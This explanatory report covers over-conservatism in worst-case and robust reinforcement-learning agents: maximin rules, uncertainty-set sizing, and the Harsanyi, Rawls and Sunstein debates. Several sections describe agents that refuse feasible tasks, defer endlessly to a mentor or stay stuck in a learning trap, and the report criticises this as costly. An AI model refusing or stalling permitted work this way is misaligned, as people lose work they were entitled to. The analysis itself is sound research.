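# Over-conservatism of worst-case and pessimistic agents under model uncertainty

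## What does it mean for an agent to plan for the worst?

An agent plans for the worst when it chooses the course of action that does best under the least favourable plausible model of its environment. This protects it from relying on a wrong model and choosing a policy that performs badly in practice. However, a policy that performs well under an unfavourable model usually gets a lower return under a favourable one. Over-conservatism is giving up more return than the desired level of protection requires. Researchers have found it in operations research, reinforcement learning (where an agent learns from rewards) and the theory of Bayesian agents, and much of it depends on how many models the agent treats as plausible.

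### Markov decision processes

Most of this work models the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to the next, a starting distribution over states, and the transition probabilities P, which give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

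A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions in the light of what the agent has observed so far. It may pick one action outright or randomise among several. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the usual yardstick is the expected discounted return:

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. If the agent knows P, its task is to find the policy with the highest R(π, P), and standard algorithms do this.

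### Chance and doubt

A policy can do badly through bad luck even when the agent's model is right, as when a fair die lands on one. It can also do badly because the model is wrong, as when the agent assumes a loaded die is fair. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the randomness of the roll "inherent uncertainty" and the doubt about whether the die is fair "parameter uncertainty". A broader term for this doubt is model uncertainty, which means not knowing which description of the environment is true.

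An agent can guard against bad luck or against a wrong model, and each calls for a different worst-case rule. To guard against bad luck, the agent considers every sequence of events that could occur under each policy and picks the policy whose worst sequence is least bad. To guard against a wrong model, it works out each policy's average return under every model that might be true and picks the policy whose lowest average is highest. An agent following the second rule still averages over luck within each model, so if it knew the model exactly, it would maximise expected return.

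Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that expected value can be a misleading guide, and García and Fernández reproduce his example of two policies in a process with three states. The risky policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but can earn as little as 44 + 2γ. The steady policy earns 310 + 2γ every time. Maximizing expected return selects the risky policy, while maximizing the worst-case return selects the steady one, which gives up one unit of average return to raise the minimum by 266. Few people would call that choice over-conservative. Planning for the worst sometimes sacrifices very little average return, so any objection to it has to be about particular cases where it sacrifices more.

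### The uncertainty set and the maximin rule

To plan against model uncertainty, an agent needs a set of models it considers plausible, called the uncertainty set and written U below. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) uses the other common name, "ambiguity set", and connects the idea to Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to.

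The set usually surrounds a nominal model, the single best estimate of the environment. In the simplest construction, which Grand-Clément describes, the designer computes the observed frequencies in a dataset of past transitions and includes every model whose probabilities lie within some distance ε of them. The designer can make ε smaller for transitions that occur often in the data and larger for rare ones. The set may also be a short list of separate hypotheses with no centre.

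The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest expected return it gets from any model in the set. Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst-case value is highest:

worst-case value of π = min over P in U of R(π, P)

maximin policy = the π that maximises [min over P in U of R(π, P)]

An MDP with an uncertainty set and this objective is called a robust MDP. Researchers often describe it as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imagined adversary then picks the model in the set on which that policy performs worst. The adversary is a mathematical device and doesn't imply that the environment is hostile. If the uncertainty set has a convenient structure, the agent can solve the game with a robust version of the Bellman equation, the recursion that links the value of a state to the values of its successors.

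Grand-Clément gives an example with only two models in the set. From a starting state, the agent moves either to a good state, which pays 1, or to a bad state, which pays 0, and then returns to the start. In one model, action a₁ always leads to the good state and a₂ to the bad one. In the other, the actions are swapped. Always playing the same action therefore has a worst-case value of zero. An agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss on every visit to the start reaches the good state half the time under either model, so its worst-case value is half of the maximum. It can do better by tossing the coin only once, observing which state it reaches, and from then on playing whichever action leads to the good state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the repeated coin toss guarantees an expected return of about 2.4 and the policy that learns guarantees about 4.3, out of a possible 4.7.

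The learning policy succeeds because the adversary must pick one model and stay with it. The agent can therefore learn from observations which model is true, though it could never learn the next roll of a fair die this way. In this example the agent also gives up no reward to learn, since its first move has the same odds of success under either model. Planning for the worst sacrifices much more reward when the informative action is also the one that could go wrong.

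### To act or to wait

The smallest such case has two options and two models. Waiting gives a certain reward of 0.2. Acting gives a reward of 1 if model A is true and 0 if model B is true. The agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to model A and 0.01 to model B.

| | Model A (0.99) | Model B (0.01) | Expected value | Worst-case value over A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

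Acting has almost five times the expected value of waiting. Maximin over both models favours waiting, because the worst case is 0.2 for waiting and 0 for acting. Randomising does not help this time. An agent that acts with probability x earns only 0.2 × (1 − x) under model B, so any chance of acting lowers its worst case.

The maximin calculation leaves out two numbers that most people would think important. The first is model A's probability of 0.99, so the agent would still wait if model B had one chance in a million. The second is the payoff of acting under model A, which could rise from 1 to 1,000 without changing the choice. An agent that maximised expected value would act whenever model A had a probability above 0.2. The maximin agent waits unless model A is certain, and over most of the range between 0.2 and certainty it gives up a lot of expected value by waiting.

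A worst-case agent can still use probability to choose which models to consider. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent ranks models by their posterior, the probability it gives each model after its observations, and adds the most probable ones to its set until their total probability exceeds a level β. Suppose model A has a posterior of 0.99. If β is 0.95, the set contains only model A, the worst-case value of acting is 1, and the agent acts. If β is 0.99, model A's posterior equals β but doesn't exceed it, so the agent adds model B. The worst-case value of acting then falls to 0, and the agent waits.

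The agent's choice changes abruptly at β = 0.99. At 0.989 it ignores model B, and at 0.99 it acts as if model B were certain. Changing β by a thousandth may therefore have no effect, or it may make the agent stop working. A designer can't tell which from the payoffs, because the location of the jump depends only on the posterior.

It also matters whether the one per cent comes from doubt about the model or from chance, even when the payoffs and odds are the same. Suppose the agent knew that acting fails at random once in a hundred tries. There would then be only one model, so the worst-case value of acting would be its average, 0.99, and a robust agent would act. An agent following Heger's worst-outcome rule would wait, because the worst possible result of acting is 0.

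### When caution becomes over-conservatism

Waiting lowers the agent's expected value by 0.79 (from 0.99 to 0.2). Whether that is over-conservative depends on what protection the designer wanted. One designer may require a return of at least 0.2 under every model with a probability of one per cent or more. Only waiting meets that requirement, so the loss is necessary. Another may want a guarantee that covers 95 per cent of the posterior. Model A alone is enough for that, so an agent with β set at 0.99 gives up 0.79 for protection the designer didn't ask for. Both agents wait, so an observer couldn't tell from their behaviour which one is over-conservative.

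Over-conservatism takes three forms, and the act-or-wait problem can stand for each of them, depending on what "wait" means.

The most obvious effect of over-conservatism is low return. The agent still does the job, but too cautiously. For example, it holds too much stock, drives too slowly, or copies an old policy that it could have improved.

In a refusal, the system does nothing, even though it could have carried out the task safely. This is harder to measure because a refused task leaves no record of what it would have earned, and a log that counts only accidents will have none to count.

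An agent can defer endlessly only if it has a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions on its behalf. A deferral rule sets the condition under which the agent hands over the choice. If that condition is too easy to meet, the agent keeps asking long after it could have decided for itself. Rewards can still look excellent, because the mentor is choosing the actions that earn them. The excess requests waste the mentor's time, which the return usually leaves out unless each request carries a penalty.

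### Where the rule came from

Maximin entered statistics through Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*, he defined minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper that treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem. Minimax is the same idea with the sign reversed, since the statistician minimises the greatest expected loss instead of maximising the lowest expected return. MacTutor also notes that opinions differ on how much this owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. But the debt is explicit in Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which interprets the decision problem as a two-person zero-sum game in von Neumann's sense.

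One of Wald's examples shows the difference between chance and doubt about the model. An inspector must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing a random sample. Chance determines which units end up in the sample. The unknown model is the share of defective units in the whole batch, and at first the inspector knows only the set of values it could take.

Wald's theory left open why a reasonable person should want to follow such a rule. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, answered with axioms about preferences. Their decision-maker holds a set C of probability distributions instead of one, and values an option f at

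J(f) = min over P in C of the expected utility of f under P

They proved that a person's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when the person chooses as if by this formula. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone indifferent between two options must find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. Grand-Clément's coin toss is an example, since it combines two actions that each have a worst case of zero into a policy with a worst case of one half.

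Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set C from the person's choices, so a large set may reflect a strong dislike of uncertainty as easily as a lack of evidence. Their axioms make the rule coherent but don't determine how large the set should be. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper they wrote with colleagues, pairs maxmin with a stricter test, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. In the act-or-wait problem, neither option passes this test, because acting does worse under model B and waiting does worse under model A. Maxmin still chooses waiting, though the evidence alone doesn't require that choice.

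In 1994, Heger applied worst-case reasoning to reinforcement learning, though to chance outcomes rather than to uncertainty about the model. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state and adjusts it up or down with experience. In Heger's version, Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), as García and Fernández present it, the new estimate is the lower of the old estimate and the value implied by the latest experience. An estimate can therefore fall but never rise. A single disastrous outcome permanently lowers an action's value, however rare the disaster is and however many successes follow.

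Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, judged the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". Gaskett (2003) tested it in a cliff world, a simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal without falling off an edge and chance can disturb its moves. García and Fernández report that Q̂-learning, which uses this criterion, was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good when the agent always took the action it rated highest. This evidence comes from one toy environment, and the agent was pessimistic about bad luck rather than about errors in its model, so the result applies to robust MDPs only by analogy.

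Gaskett also tried a compromise that values the next state partly by its best action and partly by its worst, with an adjustable weight between them. (Gaskett also called this weight β, but it is unrelated to the β in Cohen and Hutter's rule, which is a share of the posterior.) With the weight at one half, the agent was still about as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning, but it sometimes reached the goal, which the Q̂-learning agent did not.

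## Why can planning for the worst end in doing nothing?

A maximin agent can end up doing nothing in two ways. Inaction may be the only option with a guaranteed payoff, so the agent always chooses it. Or every option, including inaction, may end in disaster under some plausible model. Maximin then ranks them all equally, and the agent does nothing only if its designer made inaction the default.

### One guaranteed option

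Suppose one option yields g under every model in the uncertainty set, while each of the others yields less than g under at least one model. The first option's worst-case value is g and every other option's is lower, so the agent chooses the first. The model under which an option yields less than g can differ from one option to another.

A worst-case agent may choose to wait even when the guaranteed reward for waiting is tiny. In the act-or-wait problem, cutting that reward from 0.2 to 0.001 would not change the agent's choice, because 0.001 is still more than the 0 it would get for acting under model B.

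An agent that can randomise can sometimes avoid doing nothing. The coin toss in Grand-Clément's example guarantees half of the maximum in expectation, which would beat a small guaranteed payoff. But if the set also contained a model under which both actions always failed, the coin toss would have a worst case of 0, and the agent would take the guaranteed payoff. The condition for doing nothing is stricter when the agent can randomise, because every random mixture of the other options must also have an expected payoff below g under some model. A single model in which every option except waiting fails is enough to meet this condition.

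The agent does nothing only when the guaranteed option is inaction. If that option is an old routine, the agent keeps repeating it and gets a low return.

### No guaranteed option

Doing nothing can also lead to disaster. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. Under one model, opening the gates floods the town below. Under another, keeping them shut bursts the dam, which also floods the town. If the designer gives both floods a reward of 0, the two options tie with a worst-case value of 0.

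A tie requires the disasters to be equally bad. If the designer scores the burst dam at 0 and the flood from the gates at 0.001, the agent opens the gates, even if a burst is a thousand times less likely than the flood. But ties arise easily when rewards have a floor, because every disaster bad enough to reach the floor gets the same score. Rewards in Cohen and Hutter's set-up lie between 0 and 1, so no model can predict anything worse than a reward of 0 forever.

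When maximin leaves a tie, another part of the program has to break it. Cohen and Hutter's agent breaks ordinary ties arbitrarily, but it defers to its mentor if even its best policy has a worst-case value of 0. Another program might take the first option on a list or switch itself off. At the dam, switching off means leaving the gates shut, which is one of the two options that could flood the town. Maximin didn't select this option, and the calculation didn't show that it was safe, even though the agent would look cautious.

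When several options have the same worst-case value, a designer could do better by having the agent choose the one with the highest expected value. This gives up no protection against the worst case.

### The learning trap

An agent that waits because one model predicts a bad outcome from acting may never find out whether that model is true. In the act-or-wait problem, waiting earns 0.2 under both models, so receiving 0.2 doesn't favor either one. Model B's posterior stays at 0.01 however many times the agent waits. An agent with β set at 0.99 therefore keeps model B in its set and continues to wait.

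Acting once would reveal which model is true, because the reward is 1 under model A and 0 under model B. If B is true, the agent loses the 0.2 it would have received by waiting, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. If A is true, the agent gets an extra 0.8 at every later step, for an expected gain of 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79 per step.

Planning ahead doesn't help a maximin agent here. The table gives the total discounted reward of three policies at γ = 0.9. In the last column, a failed trial permanently ends all reward.

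| Policy | Model A | Model B, failure costs one step | Model B, failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Act once, then do whatever works better | 10 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Wait one step while checking which model is true | 9.2 | 2 | 2 |

If failure loses one step, acting once has an expected total of about 9.9, compared with 2 for waiting. The maximin agent still waits, because the worst-case total for acting is 1.8. This worst case occurs under model B, where the trial lowers the total by 0.2 and the agent learns only that it should keep waiting. The information therefore has no value under the one model that the agent's choice depends on. In Grand-Clément's coin-toss example, by contrast, learning helped under both models.

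The third policy assumes that the agent can check which model is true without giving up any reward. Its worst case is 2, the same as for waiting forever, so a maximin agent has no reason to prefer checking to waiting. If checking reduced its reward even slightly, the agent would refuse to check.

Cohen and Hutter's proof that their agent avoids unprecedented events relies on the same mechanism. They construct a copy of the true model that makes identical predictions until some event E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. Ordinary experience can raise the pessimistic copy's posterior by ruling out other models. While that posterior is above 1 − β, the copy stays in the set, and any policy that would cause E straight away has a worst-case value of 0. This is useful if E is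 a catastrophe, but the proof doesn't depend on whether E is harmful, so the same agent would also avoid a new treatment that works.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that regulators can do far better by gathering information than by responding to the worst case, at least when the response creates dangers of its own. Dangers that nobody can assign a probability to often become measurable with time, and Sunstein considers learning more about them one of the main jobs of environmental protection. A maximin agent has no preference for gathering information unless its designer builds one in.

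### When failure is permanent

The agent risks more in a trial if failure is permanent. If acting under model B ends all later reward, the agent loses 2 instead of 0.2, and the expected loss rises from 0.002 to 0.02. The expected gain over all steps, including the trial, is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so acting is still better in expectation.

If failure also does lasting harm L to other people or things, acting beats waiting forever as long as 0.01 × (2 + L) is less than 7.92, so L must be below 790. That is 395 times everything the agent would earn by waiting. The threshold depends heavily on the probability of model B, which maximin ignores. If that probability were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the threshold would be 7,990.

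However, an agent usually has options besides acting now and waiting forever. The free check delays the gain by one step and lowers the expected total from 9.9 to about 9.1, but it removes the risk of permanent harm. Checking first becomes better than an immediate trial once L exceeds about 77. So for harms between 77 and 790, an agent comparing only action and inaction would act when it should check first.

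No general method solves this problem. Cohen and Hutter note that in general environments, traps (mistakes an agent can never undo) make it impossible to bound regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than the best policy would have. An agent risks falling into a trap when it tries an untested action, but it may miss a large reward if it never does.

### Harsanyi's flight and Rawls's reply

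The economist Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin would rule out much of ordinary life. He imagines a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Someone who follows maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job in New York and death in a plane crash. They must therefore stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

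The New York job is a guaranteed option only because Harsanyi assumes that the chance of dying soon from anything except a plane crash is zero. In reality, someone who takes that job could also die, for example by being run over. Death is then the worst outcome of both jobs, so maximin ranks them equally. It no longer forbids the flight, but it fails to recommend it either.

A crash is also a chance outcome, and a robust agent averages over chance outcomes. If death scores 0, the New York job 0.2 and the Chicago job 1, and the agent knows only that the crash rate is between zero and one in 10,000, then the worst-case value of flying is 0.9999 and the agent takes the Chicago job. It would stay in New York only if its uncertainty set included a model in which this flight had more than an 80 per cent chance of crashing. Harsanyi's example is therefore an objection to Heger's worst-outcome rule,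 but it applies to a robust agent only if the uncertainty set is far too wide.

Harsanyi's more general complaint, about continuity, is that it is irrational to let a remote possibility govern a person's behaviour however little probability they give it. The act-or-wait agent has this fault, since its choice flips at β = 0.99, but the robust traveller doesn't, because the worst-case value of flying falls smoothly as the highest plausible crash rate rises.

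Harsanyi grants that maximin is reasonable when it leads to choices about as good as those that maximise expected utility. Where the two rules diverge, he thinks expected utility is always the better guide. That judgement depends on having probabilities, so it won't persuade someone who uses maximin because they have none. The act-or-wait agent does have probabilities, so the objection applies to it in full.

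Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls argued that they would follow maximin and judge each society by the position of its worst-off member. Harsanyi responded with the example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor would give the drug to the cancer patient, even though it would extend that patient's life by only a few months.

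Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't cover how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi quoted the passage and responded that a country also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He asked what number of people could possibly mark the boundary between micro and macro cases.

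The conditions for paralysis support Harsanyi on this point because they don't depend on scale. A government with one guaranteed policy is in the same position as a traveller with one guaranteed job. However, Rawls was defending his principle against the medical cases, not the flight. He also wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. The flight therefore doesn't count against the fairness standard as he defended it in 1974, but he did not defend maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty in that reply.

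### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Harsanyi assumes that his New Yorker has a safe option, but Sunstein argues that regulators usually have none. He is writing about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a danger before science has proved it. He does not object to weak versions, in which a lack of proof is simply no excuse for doing nothing. In the strong version, regulators must act whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility to count, so in this report's terms the uncertainty set is very wide.

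Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Long tests on new drugs protect patients from bad drugs but deny other patients good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Even spending money may cause deaths, because it makes people poorer. He cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million of regulatory cost, though he notes that researchers dispute the effect. Doing nothing also violates the principle, since it leaves the original danger in place.

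This resembles the dam, where no option has a guaranteed payoff. But as Sunstein himself points out, the strong principle differs from maximin. The strong principle requires a regulator to reject any option with a plausible disaster, which leaves nothing if every option has one, whereas maximin has the regulator compare the disasters and choose the option with the least bad one.

Sunstein's arsenic example shows the difference. In 2001 the US government was considering cutting the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the most pessimistic estimate, the old limit would lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year, and Sunstein calculates that spending this much might lead to up to 30 deaths. The strong principle rules out both limits. Maximin, applied to these figures alone, favours the new limit, because 30 deaths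 are fewer than 100.

That answer depends on the figures being right. Sunstein's low estimate is that the new limit would save five lives a year. If that is right and the spending causes 30 deaths, the new limit kills more people than it saves. He also reports a warning from the head of the Environmental Protection Agency that high costs could close local water systems and drive people to private wells with more arsenic in them. Nobody had estimated those deaths, and a high enough estimate would reverse the choice. So maximin lets the regulator choose, but the choice may depend on which worst cases someone happened to estimate.

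### Is inaction a graceful failure?

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen concedes that a pessimistic agent can't act if there is a plausible account of how every action ends badly. In his training method, an adversary searches for such accounts by learning a model of the world that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible. The model must still fit the agent's past observations almost as well as the best available model does. The agent learns to act inside the adversary's model, and loosening the limit on fit makes the agent more pessimistic.

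Cohen offers several remedies. More training data can show that some courses of action turned out well, and the adversary must then choose a model that fits those results. But someone has to take those actions first, and an agent in the learning trap won't, which is one reason to give it a mentor. The designer can also limit the pessimism to certain questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and let the agent act on ordinary probabilities for the rest. Cohen's example of a worry to leave out is that God might hate people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A model with that rule is more complicated than one without it, so a penalty for complexity can also stop the adversary from choosing it.

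Cohen writes that if an agent still turns out too cautious, this would be "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one". He makes this point in a single sentence and doesn't discuss what the agent leaves undone when it stops.

He is right about many tasks. If a program declines to draft a letter, its user is no worse off than before and can write the letter or ask someone else. But he would be wrong about the dam, because the water keeps rising while the program does nothing. An agent halfway through a task may also have no harmless way to stop, like a driverless car in fast traffic.

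Such cases are easy to overlook. Sunstein thinks that the precautionary principle appeals to people partly because they believe nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human intervention. People also mind losses more than missed gains of the same size. A designer who treats inaction as safe without checking may be making the same mistakes.

The loss also depends on how long the agent refuses to act. In the act-or-wait problem, refusing once loses 0.79 in expected reward, and refusing forever loses 7.92 at γ = 0.9. The agent won't start acting by itself, because waiting never gives it a reason to. Someone else has to notice that it has stopped and either supply evidence or change its uncertainty set. If nobody is watching, a small loss at each step can add up to most of the reward the agent could have earned.

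A designer can check some of this in advance by calculating the worst-case value of doing nothing over the same uncertainty set used for every other option. If that value is as low as the others, doing nothing is not a safe default. The agent then needs a different default, such as holding the situation steady while it calls an operator, and the designer has to check the worst case of that default too.

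## How do the size and shape of the uncertainty set affect a robust policy?

A robust agent chooses its policy by finding, for every state and action, the least favourable transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. A larger set allows worse probabilities in each state, and the set's shape determines whether the worst probabilities for every state can occur together.

### The robust Bellman equation

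The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over transition probabilities to the ordinary one. In it, v(s) stands for the highest worst-case value that a policy can have from state s onwards:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)]

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, p gives the probability of each next state s′, and U(s,a) is the part of the uncertainty set for that state and action. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, trace the method to two 2005 papers, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, who proved that the equation gives the correct worst-case value when the adversary can choose p separately for each state and action. To solve it, the agent starts with any guess at the values, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats. Each round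 multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Designers often let U(s,a) contain every p within an L1 distance ψ of the nominal probabilities, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Moving probability m from one next state to another changes two entries by m each, so it adds 2m to this distance. The adversary therefore does the most damage by moving a total probability of ψ/2 from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest.

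In a simple example, a state has two actions, each with an immediate reward of 1, and three possible next states worth 10, 6 and 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent has 25 times as much data on action b as on action a, so the radius of b's uncertainty set is a fifth as large.

| | Nominal probabilities | Radius | Worst probabilities | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
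| Action a | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 7.12 | 6.22 |
| Action b | 0, 1, 0 | 0.04 | 0, 0.98, 0.02 | 6.40 | 6.29 |

An agent that trusted the nominal model would choose a. The robust agent chooses b, partly because b's outcomes are less spread out and partly because it is less uncertain about b. Offline reinforcement learning similarly penalises actions with little data. Halving the radius of a's uncertainty set to 0.1 would raise a's worst-case value to 6.67 and make the robust agent choose a.

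### Where the radius comes from

A designer usually wants a set that contains the true transition probabilities with some confidence 1 − δ. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) give a short four-step derivation of the standard radius.

1. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is twice the largest error on any group of next states. If the data overstate the chance of landing in some group by 0.1, they understate the chance of landing outside it by 0.1, and the distance is at least 0.2.
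2. For one group, the observed frequency is an average of n yes-or-no observations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average can stray from its mean, puts the probability of an error of ψ/2 or more at no more than exp(−nψ²/2).
3. With S states there are 2^S groups. Adding up their error probabilities gives at most 2^S × exp(−nψ²/2).
4. There are S × A pairs of a state and an action, so each pair gets an equal share of the permitted error, δ/(SA). Setting the bound in step 3 equal to this share and solving for ψ gives the radius.

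ψ = √[(2/n) × log(S A 2^S / δ)]

With 20 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 samples for each state-action pair, the logarithm is 21.2 and the radius is about 0.21. The adversary can then move about 10 per cent of the probability to the worst state at every step.

Suppose the worst state is a breakdown that ends all reward, and that none of the samples contains one. The set still includes models in which every step has about a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown, so the agent values a 20-step plan as though it had only about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding one. The data justify much less pessimism. If the true breakdown rate for a state-action pair were 0.74 per cent, the chance of seeing no breakdown in 1,000 samples would be only one in 1,600, which is that pair's share of δ. At that rate, a 20-step plan would have an 86 per cent chance of avoiding a breakdown.

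The gap arises because the radius covers errors on every group of next states, and the breakdown state is only one of these groups. Of the logarithm's value of 21.2, 13.9 comes from the 2^S term, 4.4 from the number of pairs and only 3.0 from δ. Doubling the number of states to 40 would also double the number of pairs, and keeping the same radius would then take about 1,700 samples for each pair, or roughly 270,000 in total instead of 80,000. For the same problem, halving the radius takes four times as many samples.

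Petrik and Russell also derive a smaller radius for problems in which the designer can rank the states from best to worst, such as an inventory where more stock is never worse. Most of the groups then don't help the adversary, so S replaces 2^S in the formula. In the 20-state example, the radius falls to 0.14 and the share that escapes rises to 22 per cent, twice as much as before but still far below 86 per cent.

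### Why a confidence region protects too much

When the uncertainty set contains the true model, a policy's robust value can't exceed its true value. The standard construction therefore gives a lower bound on true value that holds for every policy at once with confidence 1 − δ. Petrik and Russell argue that this guarantee is stronger than an agent needs, for two reasons.

An agent follows only one policy, so it needs a lower bound only for that policy. Bounding the policies it rejected makes the uncertainty set larger without adding protection. The agent's final calculation also uses only one list of state values. A confidence region guarantees that the worst-case average of the next state's value is below the true average for every possible list, including lists chosen after seeing the true model. From a Bayesian point of view, the agent's list is fixed once the data are in and only the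 true model remains uncertain, so the guarantee needs to hold only for that list.

In one of their small examples, there are three states and one action, and the required confidence is 90 per cent. An agent has seen ten transitions from a state: three to the first state, two to the second and five to the third. The Hoeffding radius is 1.05, so the adversary may move 52 per cent of the probability. If the third state has value 1 and the others have value 0, the worst-case average is 0, because the adversary can remove all of the observed 50 per cent. With a uniform prior, however, the posterior probability that the true chance of reaching the third state is below 0.22 is about one in thirty, which is this state-action pair's full share of the permitted error. A lower bound of 0.22 would therefore also meet the required confidence for these values.

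### Credible sets and RSVF

Petrik and Russell test two constructions that use the posterior. The simpler one is a Bayesian credible set. For each state-action pair, they draw many possible transition probabilities from the posterior and use the average as the nominal model. They then measure each draw's L1 distance from that average and pick the smallest radius that leaves out no more than a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws. This set is still a confidence region in the sense above, so its guarantee covers every policy. It is smaller than the set built from Hoeffding's inequality mainly because a prior can rule out models that the inequality can't.

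The second construction, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), drops the requirement that the set contain the true model. It works in a loop:

1. Start with one guess at the state values, and put it on a list.
2. For each pair and each set of values on the list, use posterior draws to find the level that the true average of the next state's value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
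3. For each pair, build the smallest L1 ball that includes at least one model at or below that level for every set of values on the list. The centre of the ball can move.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new policy and new state values.
5. If the balls are also safe for the new values, stop. Otherwise add the new values to the list and return to step 2.

The uncertainty set can be a very small ball because it needs to contain only one sufficiently bad model for each value function under consideration. If there is only one value function, the ball can shrink to a point. The iterative algorithm may never finish, in which case it can fall back on credible sets for the state-action pairs that still fail its test.

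In their first experiment, Petrik and Russell used one state, one action and five next states worth 1 to 5. They generated 200 datasets of each size from a known model and computed a lower bound on the true value from each at 95 per cent confidence. Credible sets gave tighter bounds than either Hoeffding set, and RSVF gave tighter bounds still. The nominal model came closest to the true value on average but offered no meaningful guarantee. RSVF's bounds were too high 5 per cent of the time, which is about the rate that 95 per cent confidence allows. The Hoeffding and credible-set bounds were never too high, so those sets were larger than the stated confidence required.

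The results were more mixed in full MDPs. Russel and Petrik ran 100 repetitions with an uninformative prior on RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent can drift downstream for a small reward or swim upstream with difficulty for a large one. Credible sets barely improved on Hoeffding sets, but RSVF did much better than both. In a second problem, a manager had to decide when to treat a growing pest population, with 20 population levels and a prior that reflected the true growth model. Credible sets helped more here, and in an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) found that RSVF's bounds were tighter than those from credible sets by almost a factor of two. But no robust method, including RSVF, gave a bound that was too high in any repetition of either problem. Russel and Petrik attribute this remaining conservatism to the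 division of δ among many state-action pairs, the approximate way of building the balls, and the assumption that the adversary can choose separately for each pair.

The Bayesian results depend on the prior and the number of draws. In the population problem, with 40 pairs and 90 per cent confidence, the set for each pair may leave out one model in 400. The program made 1,000 draws for each pair, so the two or three most extreme draws determined the radius. The experiments measure how close the guaranteed return comes to the best achievable return, but a tighter guarantee doesn't always mean a better policy, because two sets can lead to the same policy and therefore the same return. A loose guarantee still does harm when it leads decision-makers to reject a good policy or changes which policy the agent picks.

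### The shape around a single state and action

Two uncertainty sets with the same confidence level can give very different worst cases, because one allows larger errors where they reduce the return most. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, change the set's shape by giving each next state a weight in the L1 distance. The weight is proportional to how far that state's value lies from the midpoint between the best and worst values. Moving probability from the best state to the worst therefore uses more of the radius than moving the same amount between middling states. The designer first needs a rough estimate of the state values.

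The experiments compared plain and weighted sets on four simulated problems, with 100 simulated samples for each state and action. The table gives the return that each set guaranteed at 95 per cent confidence.

| | Hoeffding, plain | Hoeffding, weighted | Credible set, plain | Credible set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 490 | 655 | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Pest population | −110,656 | −89,607 | −107,348 | −7,552 |
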